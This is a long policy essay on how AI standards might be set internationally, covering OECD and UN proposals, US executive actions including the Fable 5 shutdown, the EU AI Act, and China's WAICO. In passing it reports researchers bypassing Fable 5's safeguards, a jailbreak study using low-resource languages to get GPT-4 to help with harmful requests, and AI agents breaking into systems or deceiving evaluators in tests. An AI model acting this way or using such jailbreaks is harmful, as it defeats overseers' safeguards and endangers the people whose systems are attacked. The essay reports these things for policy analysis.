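In an October 2026 essay in IPS Journal, a former OECD chief of staff who also worked on G20 negotiations recalls that governments have created institutions quickly in a crisis when they started with the job that needed doing. For example, they set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and a task force against money laundering in 1989.

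For AI, the job would include setting standards, arranging independent evaluations and coordinating a response when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The former official supports the Call for Control but thinks it should go further, with mandatory risk registers and an emergency mechanism. Evaluations should also consider AI's effects on people. The former official is therefore arguing for a new international institution, built on methods the OECD already uses.

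One of those methods comes from the OECD's convention against bribery. An independent technical body assesses each country, and the members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so a single country cannot block it. Countries' laws must be equivalent but need not be identical, a principle called functional equivalence. A country with a single AI law and a country with separate AI rules for banks and hospitals could then both pass the assessment.

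Deciding which officials should attend may be harder. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members send officials with roughly the same responsibilities. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the former official says that those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. At an AI meeting, a telecoms regulator from one country might therefore have to negotiate with a trade official from another. OpenAI's network has an advantage because safety institutes do similar work, but they too generally cannot give companies orders.

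OpenAI wants the United States to lead and would let only national governments make standards legally binding. Britain wants the G20's members to share the lead and make a political commitment. Amodei and the former OECD official both want outside checks on states, which require much more trust than sharing a test.

### One institution or many?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international regimes to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a single AI organisation. They argue that a central body would have more political power and would spare governments the work of following many overlapping bodies, which matters most to poor countries with few diplomats. But a central body may have to weaken its rules to attract members, and it can be hard to reform and slow. For example, about twenty countries finished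 the first postwar round of trade talks in less than a year, in 1947, while more than 120 needed over seven years for the round that ended in 1994.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that the design of institutions matters more than their number. A good central institution with a coherent set of tasks could help, but being stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and advised watching whether the scattered bodies began to organise themselves.

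Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, favour a central organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. States could refuse imports that rely on AI from an uncertified country. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, think that rivalry between states and disagreement over priorities make strong new institutions unrealistic. They would improve the existing bodies and the coordination between them. Trager and colleagues have the better answer to a country that refuses to cooperate, because that country would lose trade. But their plan works only if large markets agree to block the imports, and some of the largest may themselves refuse to cooperate.

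Having many bodies also allows "forum shopping", in which a government or company picks the one that suits it best. A company might, for example, get a certificate from a lenient scheme and show it to a hospital that does not know the scheme is lenient. In the 1980s rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from a specialised UN agency into trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return for stricter rules. Faveri and colleagues want rules to overlap deliberately, partly to prevent forum shopping.

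But Cihon, Maas and Kemp point out that forum shopping can also be useful. In the 1990s, a group of governments frustrated with slow UN negotiations on landmines wrote a ban outside those talks. Most countries have since joined, though the United States, Russia and China have not. A similar group could write strong AI standards without waiting for everyone, but gaps in membership would be more serious for AI because the United States and China, which have the leading developers, could be the ones missing.

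There are some signs that the AI bodies are organising themselves. The G20 took its principles from the OECD, which also runs the G7's reporting scheme for companies. OpenAI's answers appear in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. This coordination saves companies some duplicate work, but gives none of the bodies responsibility for an emergency. The former OECD official noticed the problem at the Security Council, where many members said its work should not impinge on other UN agencies.

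### Will companies write rules that suit them?

Companies already have a large part in writing standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work on the joint ISO and IEC committee and in an American government-led consortium. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half of the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. These numbers do not prove that companies weakened any standard, but they suggest that companies can more easily afford to take part. A developer can pay an employee to work on drafts for weeks, while a patients' group would have to raise the money.

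A company can gain from a standard without weakening it. It might propose a test that depends on its own software, or require paperwork that a rival with ten employees cannot afford to prepare. Wasi and colleagues warn about both, and recommend open standards with free examples that small firms can copy. Altman told the Council that standards should not entrench existing companies. Lehane wants the strictest American rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which would burden OpenAI and its closest rivals but spare small firms.

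Companies also disagree. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested to the Council that companies should have to share full records of what their AI agents do, and called for more use of open-source tools. His company hosts open models, so he has commercial interests too, but they differ from OpenAI's. A committee that includes both companies is less likely to write a rule that benefits only one of them.

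Rivalry between developers gives less protection where their interests coincide, for example in avoiding licences or blaming competition for their speed. Bengio told the Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, and called the race "the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. But more than 1,200 employees at leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

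Agreements among companies alone also carry a legal risk. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Governments could reduce both problems by having companies explain what they can measure and public officials decide which results are good enough. OpenAI's plan allows for this, but officials would need enough expertise to disagree with the companies. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, expects industry recommendations to heavily influence how the United States coordinates with China on AI risk.

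### Will the countries left out accept the result?

The network that OpenAI wants to build on includes one African country, Kenya, and none from Latin America. It also does not include China, whose developers make capable models that people around the world can download. Those developers could ignore the standards, which worries supporters of a UN body.

OpenAI's case for American leadership may persuade officials in Washington, but it gives China, and perhaps Brazil, a reason to stay out of a US-led framework. "Leading now will determine whether the United States shapes the global AI framework", the company wrote, according to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*. It added that leadership would affect the strength of the networks that the United States and its allies already have.

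Countries can adopt a standard that they did not write, as China did when the G20 endorsed principles taken from the OECD. But those principles were broad and required little of governments. A country would find it harder to accept a standard from a group that had excluded it if that standard determined which models pass a test or which incidents a company must report to foreign officials. Functional equivalence would help by letting a newcomer keep its own laws, but the newcomer would still have had no say in the results those laws must achieve.

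OpenAI also needs the American government to agree to take on this role. The day after the company published its plan, President Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, The Indian Express reported. Voluntary technical standards run from the Commerce Department may be one of the few kinds of international standard his administration would accept, which could help explain why OpenAI asked for so few binding rules.

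## The case for leaving AI rules to each country

The Trump administration thinks each country should make its own rules for AI, so it seems unwilling to go much further than voluntary standards run from Washington. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, and he told other governments to do the same for their own people. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

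Donald Trump had taken the same position at the General Assembly a day earlier. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports him saying he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and comparing people who warn about AI to people who warned about global warming. He also announced that his government would call AI "super intelligence" in official documents (*Trump renames AI 'super intelligence,' rejects international oversight*, The Korea Times, 2026).

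Kratsios had made a similar speech to the Council in September 2025. The NBC News report *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes the reply from Gill, the UN's technology envoy, that it was "a misrepresentation" to say the UN was getting into the regulation of AI, which would stay with sovereign jurisdictions. Both men want national governments to regulate AI, but they disagree about whether shared tests and definitions would slowly turn into rules. Kratsios has some reason to worry, since voluntary standards often become compulsory in practice, but only when a government or a large buyer chooses to require them.

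### Reasons to avoid common rules

Kratsios's main argument is that national lawmakers are accountable to voters, who can elect someone to change an AI law they dislike but cannot vote out a standards committee. Countries may also have good reasons to want different laws. For example, a common standard for scan-reading software might not suit both a country with plenty of radiologists and one with so few that many patients' scans would go unread without the software. The second country might accept software that the first would reject.

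Another argument is that a regulator cannot govern AI without understanding it. Kratsios told the Council that the United States had worked with frontier laboratories on testing new capabilities and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws. US government evaluators also test foreign models. In May 2026 they judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The UN has no comparable testing team, so a UN regulator would depend on governments or companies for much of its evidence.

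But most governments don't have such a team either, so the argument from expertise supports rules made by the US or UK more than rules made by every country. A small country might get the expertise most cheaply through a shared body.

Adopting common rules early could also spread one mistake to every country. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and in 2024 the EU's AI Act used a threshold of 10^25 to identify models that might pose systemic risks. Developers then found that they could improve a model considerably by letting it compute for longer when answering a question, which a threshold based on training does not capture. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 without needing the agreement of other governments, whereas changing a threshold set by treaty would have required negotiation.

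Different national rules also let governments learn from one another. Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1932 that a single American state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The same reasoning can apply to countries if someone compares the results and the damage from a failed experiment stays within the country that tried it. Comparing results is hard if each country counts incidents differently. Whether the damage stays within one country depends on the rule. A lenient rule on AI in job interviews mostly affects that country's own applicants, but a lenient rule on models that can attack computer networks might affect people anywhere.

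Finally, limits on a country's AI companies may help their foreign rivals. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States leads China "by a lot" and that whoever wins in AI wins overall. The lead may be smaller than he suggested. The National Law Review reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. If American law had held back the American models, some customers would probably have moved to Chinese ones.

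This is a good argument against a limit that only the United States adopts. An agreed limit would hold back China too, if China complied and others could verify that it did. The administration's case against common rules therefore depends heavily on whether verification is possible. Kratsios and Trump did not discuss this in the passages that news outlets reported.

### What the United States does instead

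On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). It also directed the agencies to build a classified test of a model's ability to attack computer systems. A developer could then choose to ask whether its unreleased model qualified for the framework (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, 2026).

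Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a binding order to Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model, and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks that it should have refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes the order, which used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

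Fable 5 came back on 1 July. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies first at the government's request.

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June, so the criticism does not come only from Trump's opponents. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

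The public part of the American approach came on 29 September, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems
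- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The measures are voluntary for now, though the accord states that it may make sense to turn them into law at some point. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Companies do not have to publish the audit results either. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other".

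### Does the American record support the argument?

The shutdown is good evidence that a national government can act quickly. The Commerce Department intervened within days of the models' release, and Anthropic complied the same evening. No international organisation could have done that. Anyone who thinks the danger was real has a strong reason to leave such decisions to governments that have power over developers.

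It is less clear that the government understood the danger. Anthropic said that other models already on the market could do the same things and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government never publicly disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. According to the Atlantic Council, an anonymous White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after spending hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

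The shutdown also undermines the claim that no new rules are needed. After Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Trump wrote that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. But the export controls it had used in June were poorly suited to the task. The Atlantic Council explains that such controls normally target defined uses, such as developing a weapon, whereas the June order cut off a whole class of users from an entire service. If officials have to stretch an old law to deal with a new model, they probably need a better law.

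These measures also weaken Kratsios's argument about accountability. He said the people's representatives would legislate, but Congress wrote none of the measures. The president ordered the framework, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter, and company leaders signed the accord. Voters cannot easily judge officials by criteria they are not allowed to read.

De Mooy thinks that security reviews before release are reasonable, and that the government could publish the threshold for a review while keeping its test methods secret. Export rules on encryption did this for decades by stating the key length at which controls applied. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill before Congress in August, would require more transparency, independent audits and security testing. Such a law would answer most of these criticisms and still be purely American, so the record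 weakens the case for no rules much more than the case for national rules.

Washington's advice to other governments is also somewhat inconsistent. Kratsios told governments to regulate for their own people, but three weeks earlier he had urged the G20 countries to regulate AI lightly, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. A government that took seriously the advice to regulate for its own people might well decide against light regulation.

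### Who writes the "global" standard?

Some scholars and campaigners in Africa, Asia and Latin America distrust global standards because they worry that a few rich governments and large companies will write them and everyone else will have to follow them.

The early record gives some support to those who would leave AI rules to each country. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 sets of principles and found that the United States and Britain had produced more than a third of them. No African or South American country had issued any independently of an international body. Representation has since improved, and the African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024.

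A standard can also suit a country badly, even if it is well intended. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan et al., 2021), a study by a Google team, drew on interviews with 36 researchers and activists and found that common fairness tests rest on Western assumptions. A check for bias by race and sex will miss discrimination by caste. Data from one phone may describe several people, because many Indian women share a phone with their family, and people who are not online may be missing from the data. A lender in Delhi could therefore pass an imported fairness test and still treat many applicants unfairly.

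Language causes similar trouble for safety tests. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to help with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. The figures for GPT-4 do not describe today's models, but they show why a South African regulator might want its own tests rather than a certificate based on English ones.

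Infrastructure also differs between countries. Requiring every clinic to keep a constant connection to a monitoring service is reasonable in Oslo, but would amount to a ban for a rural clinic with daily power cuts.

Local rules, however, do not give a small country power over a foreign developer, which may prefer to leave a small market rather than retrain a model for it. For this reason, some people who share the criticism want a stronger UN. Oweke's bloc of 134 developing countries can together demand things that none could get alone, and each has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States. They could ask for standards that set a goal, such as testing a system on the people it will be used for, and leave the details to each country.

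China makes a version of this argument. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should not become a "rich countries' and rich people's game", dpa-AFX reported. He also warned that rival technology blocs would produce fragmented standards and incompatible systems, which would especially hurt smaller nations. China has its own interest here, since its companies would gain if fewer countries tied themselves to American technology.

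American officials instead offer developing countries access to American products. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said that real sovereignty over AI means "owning and using best-in-class technology" and does not require a country to build everything itself. He also recalled that Trump had repealed a Biden-era export rule that put partners such as India in a "second tier", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Helberg, an under secretary of state, argued in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026) that the UN is pressing every country to own its computers, data and models, and that copying what already exists elsewhere is likely to keep a country behind.

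Helberg has a point about cost, because few countries can afford to build a frontier model. But he published the essay on 23 June, while Fable 5 was switched off around the world. Indian companies that had followed Kratsios's advice and built on the model had lost access because of a decision in which India had no say. At the G7 summit that month, French president Emmanuel Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch".

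Leading Chinese models avoid this risk because anyone can download them and run them locally. But they leave another problem for local rules, because a government may find it hard to make the original developer fix a model that people already run on their own machines.

### Harm that starts in another country

National rules have the most difficulty with harm that comes from abroad, as when an American company's AI agent got into an Australian government website. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objected that Kratsios, in his 2025 speech, had not explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from, for example, a pandemic caused by a weapon made abroad with AI's help.

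Countries can protect the targets of AI-driven attacks, which gives supporters of national rules a partial answer. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against such attacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The ECB needed no agreement with Washington or Beijing because it already supervises those banks. A health ministry could make similar demands of hospitals. These defences work whoever built the attacking model, but they are expensive, and they help least in the low-income countries that have almost no teams able to respond to AI incidents.

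The United States argues that governments can share information and good practice without common rules. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Helberg said in June the administration saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues and was talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain security threats. For example, a developer that found its model exploiting a software flaw could tell its government, which would warn others so that they could fix it. Governments that trust each other can do this within hours, and they may share more in a small group than in a forum of 193 states.

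Information sharing works best for flaws that everyone wants to fix, and is less reliable when the information embarrasses whoever holds it. PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations that AI models broke into during tests in 2026 never noticed. They depended on the developer to tell them. Countries outside the circle of allies might not get a warning. It is also unclear whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments, a question Conner raises.

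The United States could solve part of this without an international organisation by requiring its developers to notify victims abroad and their governments. But American lawmakers answer to American voters, and the people who would benefit most from such a law live elsewhere.

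## The view that the largest powers and markets decide

Supporters of the UN, technical bodies and national rules disagree about who should write AI standards. Some scholars of international politics think this choice matters less than it seems. In their view, the governments with the largest markets decide the rules that companies follow, and international organisations mostly record what those governments have already agreed.

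Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, made the best-known argument of this kind about governments. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explained how one large market's rules can spread to companies elsewhere without an international agreement.

### Drezner's theory

Drezner (2007) argues in *All Politics Is Global* that a common standard forces some companies to redesign their products and some regulators to rewrite their laws, so each government wants the others to change. A government with a large home market can best insist on this, because its own companies depend less on exports while foreign companies need its customers. Drezner therefore defines a great power by the size of its internal market. In 2007 he counted two, the United States and the EU.

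His predictions depend on how far the great powers disagree with each other and how far other countries disagree with them.

| Great powers | Other countries | What Drezner expects |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Mostly want the same | Harmonised standards that nearly everyone applies |
| Agree | Want something else | "Club" standards, which the great powers write in a small body and press others to adopt |
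| Disagree | Are close to one power or the other | Rival standards, with each power recruiting allies |
| Disagree | Want something else again | "Sham" standards, which governments sign but do not enforce |

Financial regulation is one of his examples of a club. Rich countries wrote the rules in small bodies and then pressed others to follow them. Genetically modified crops produced rival standards, because the EU and the United States each backed the international agreement that suited its own farmers and consumers.

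When smaller states want a rule that no great power supports, they can often get a text adopted in a body where they have the votes, but Drezner expects it to have little effect. He treats access to medicines as a partial exception. In 2001 developing countries and campaigners won a declaration from the world's trade ministers that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health.

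Drezner accepts that international organisations spare governments from negotiating every issue from scratch, help them monitor one another, and make pressure on a reluctant country look more legitimate. But he argues that they cannot do these things effectively against the wishes of the great powers.

The theory is better at predicting who can block a rule than what a government will want. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, under President Biden. A year later the Trump administration told the UN that it rejected international oversight of AI, although the American market had hardly changed. It is also circular to explain each outcome by saying that the great powers must have wanted it, so testing the theory requires evidence of what they wanted before they agreed.

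Market size is only one source of power over AI. The EU has about 450 million consumers but few frontier developers, so it has more influence over what companies sell than over what they build. The United States has a large market, most of the leading developers and control over exports of the most advanced chips. A medium-sized country can also have influence if it has something other countries need. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips.

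### The Brussels effect

Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies often apply an EU rule to their products worldwide, even though the EU has asked them to do so only in Europe. She gives five conditions for this:

- The market is so large that companies will not give it up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and legal power to enforce the rule.
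- The rule is stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets it is usually legal in other countries too.
- The rule depends on where the customers are, so a company cannot escape it by moving its offices.
- Making one version of the product for everyone costs less than making several.

A company that already meets the European rule may also want its own government to adopt it, so that domestic rivals face the same costs.

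Whether AI meets the last condition depends on the requirement. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no developer wants to train a separate one for Europe. Rules about training data or pre-release testing are therefore likely to affect everyone who uses the model. Rules about labels, age checks or which questions a chatbot will answer may not spread, because a company can vary these by country with software that runs on top of the model. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise expected only parts of the EU's AI rules to spread.

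A company can also release a product late in Europe or not at all. In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of downloadable models, under a licence that did not allow individuals and companies based in the EU to use the versions that could process images. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. Europeans lost access to those versions without the European rules protecting people elsewhere.

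### What happened with the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission had independent experts, with Bengio among the chairs, draft a code of practice to explain how developers could meet these duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers must assess whether a model could help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks, manipulate people or escape human control. They must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

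Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses still has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Cohere from Canada. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

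This is fairly good evidence for Bradford. Most of the leading American developers accepted detailed European expectations while their own government had no comparable law. Because they test each model once, users in Kenya or Brazil may benefit too. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published safety policies on some of the same subjects, so the code partly repeated what these companies said they were already doing. It is hard to know how much they would have accepted if the EU had asked for something they strongly opposed, such as a licence before training a model.

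The EU has been less firm about the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for hiring and lending from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices and other products that already need safety approval from August 2027 to August 2028. The skin-cancer software in the invented case would probably be in the second group if a European hospital bought it.

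The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. It was also under pressure from companies and Washington. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The following month Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American firms.

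The proposed delay shows that a large market is not enough on its own. A company that expects a deadline to move has less reason to redesign its product, and the EU has to consider what its own industry and largest trading partners will tolerate. Drezner's theory, in which great powers can put pressure on each other, explains this better than Bradford's. The delay does not show that the EU gave up on regulating frontier AI, because it left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

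### Models that anyone can download

The Brussels effect depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, may not need European customers. Once people have copied the file, the developer cannot take it back and regulators cannot stop it at the border.

Regulators can still restrict the services built on the model. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' personal data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the model's weights and run them on their own computers.

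The United States has had similar difficulty. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes an American order requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems and stop buying them. Microsoft had already made DeepSeek's R1 model available to its commercial customers. The order covered only government use and purchases, so other American customers could still use a Chinese model hosted by an American company.

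That example also shows where a government could act. Most hospitals and banks do not want to run a large model on their own machines, so they usually rent access from a cloud company, which has offices, staff and assets that a regulator can reach. A government could require the cloud company to test any model it offers, or require the hospital to test the finished system on its own patients. Either rule would apply whether the developer was in California or Hangzhou, even if it did not cooperate.

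Neither rule would stop a criminal group that runs the model on rented or stolen computers. To prevent that, someone has to test the model before its developer publishes the weights. Only a government with power over the developer can require such a test, and for many of the best downloadable models that is the Chinese government.

### China's position

China says it wants common rules that every country helps to write. In July 2025 Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, told a conference in Shanghai that AI governance was fragmented and countries should quickly form a global framework with broad agreement. According to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025), he promised to share open-source technology and expertise, especially with developing countries, and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few states or companies. He also complained about shortages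 of chips and barriers to the movement of talent.

Xi Jinping, China's president, gave the White House much the same message in September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports him saying that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". China would benefit if the United States were less guarded, since US restrictions limit its access to advanced chips. Its concern about safety may still be sincere, but it may want concessions on chips in return for cooperation.

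China already regulates AI at home in some detail. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that the binding rules apply mostly to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These companies may have to pass a security assessment and register before launch. They must also label AI-generated content, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms.

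China deals with the more extreme risks through guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. American developers describe similar dangers. The framework does not give independent evaluators a legal right to follow a model's training. Zhao's account also suggests that a developer might avoid many of the binding rules if it only published weights and ran no public service in China.

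### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created an international organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered there. Guterres attended the ceremony. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The United States and the EU's members did not join.

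Under the agreement, WAICO is to promote cooperation and global governance and to help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Chinese state news agency mentioned no power to inspect companies, make binding rules or punish members. It also didn't say when the agreement would take effect, which usually requires ratification. For now, WAICO is better understood as a China-led forum than as a regulator.

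WAICO has nevertheless attracted more members. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, a column in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, puts the number at 37 and compares WAICO with Pax Silica, an American-led group of 26 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. On 15 November the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica announced another declaration on protecting these supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings".

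This looks like the rivalry that Drezner predicts when great powers disagree, with each side recruiting allies. But Pax Silica is about supply chains and WAICO has yet to publish a safety standard, so the two groups do not yet give companies conflicting safety rules. Many smaller countries are also not choosing a side. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups and signed the Call for Control. Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing within days of signing the American declaration.

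WAICO could still become important. China has several leading developers and, unlike the UN General Assembly, the legal power to make them follow a standard. If WAICO's members agreed on a test for downloadable models and China wrote it into law, the test would affect users in many countries that had never joined.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing have made their few agreements on AI directly with each other. In 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little else followed until May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups.

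The clearest agreement text dates from Xi's visit to Washington that September. The White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American version beside China's, which has almost the same wording. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text used "AI".

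The channel is supposed to stop an AI accident from turning into a security crisis. If an agent that a Chinese company had lost control of attacked an American power grid, a prompt call from Beijing might persuade Washington that the Chinese government had not ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. According to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the channel was still not working in mid-November, and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

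The dialogue could eventually bring the United States and China closer to a common standard. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If American and Chinese evaluators came to trust similar tests, an international body could publish those tests for everyone else. The organisation would then be recording an agreement the powers had already reached, as Drezner expects.

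Trump has set limits on this cooperation. After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China, because a country in the lead has no reason to share (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Two governments can warn each other about accidents without slowing down, but a limit on model capabilities would require each to hold back its own development and check that the other had done the same.

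The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have at least minimal guardrails on AI. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which drew on Reuters.

The official Chinese account does not confirm the agreement on guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for human control, but it does not mention minimum guardrails. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The "minimum guardrails" are therefore one leader's description of a conversation, and a company could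 not comply with them.

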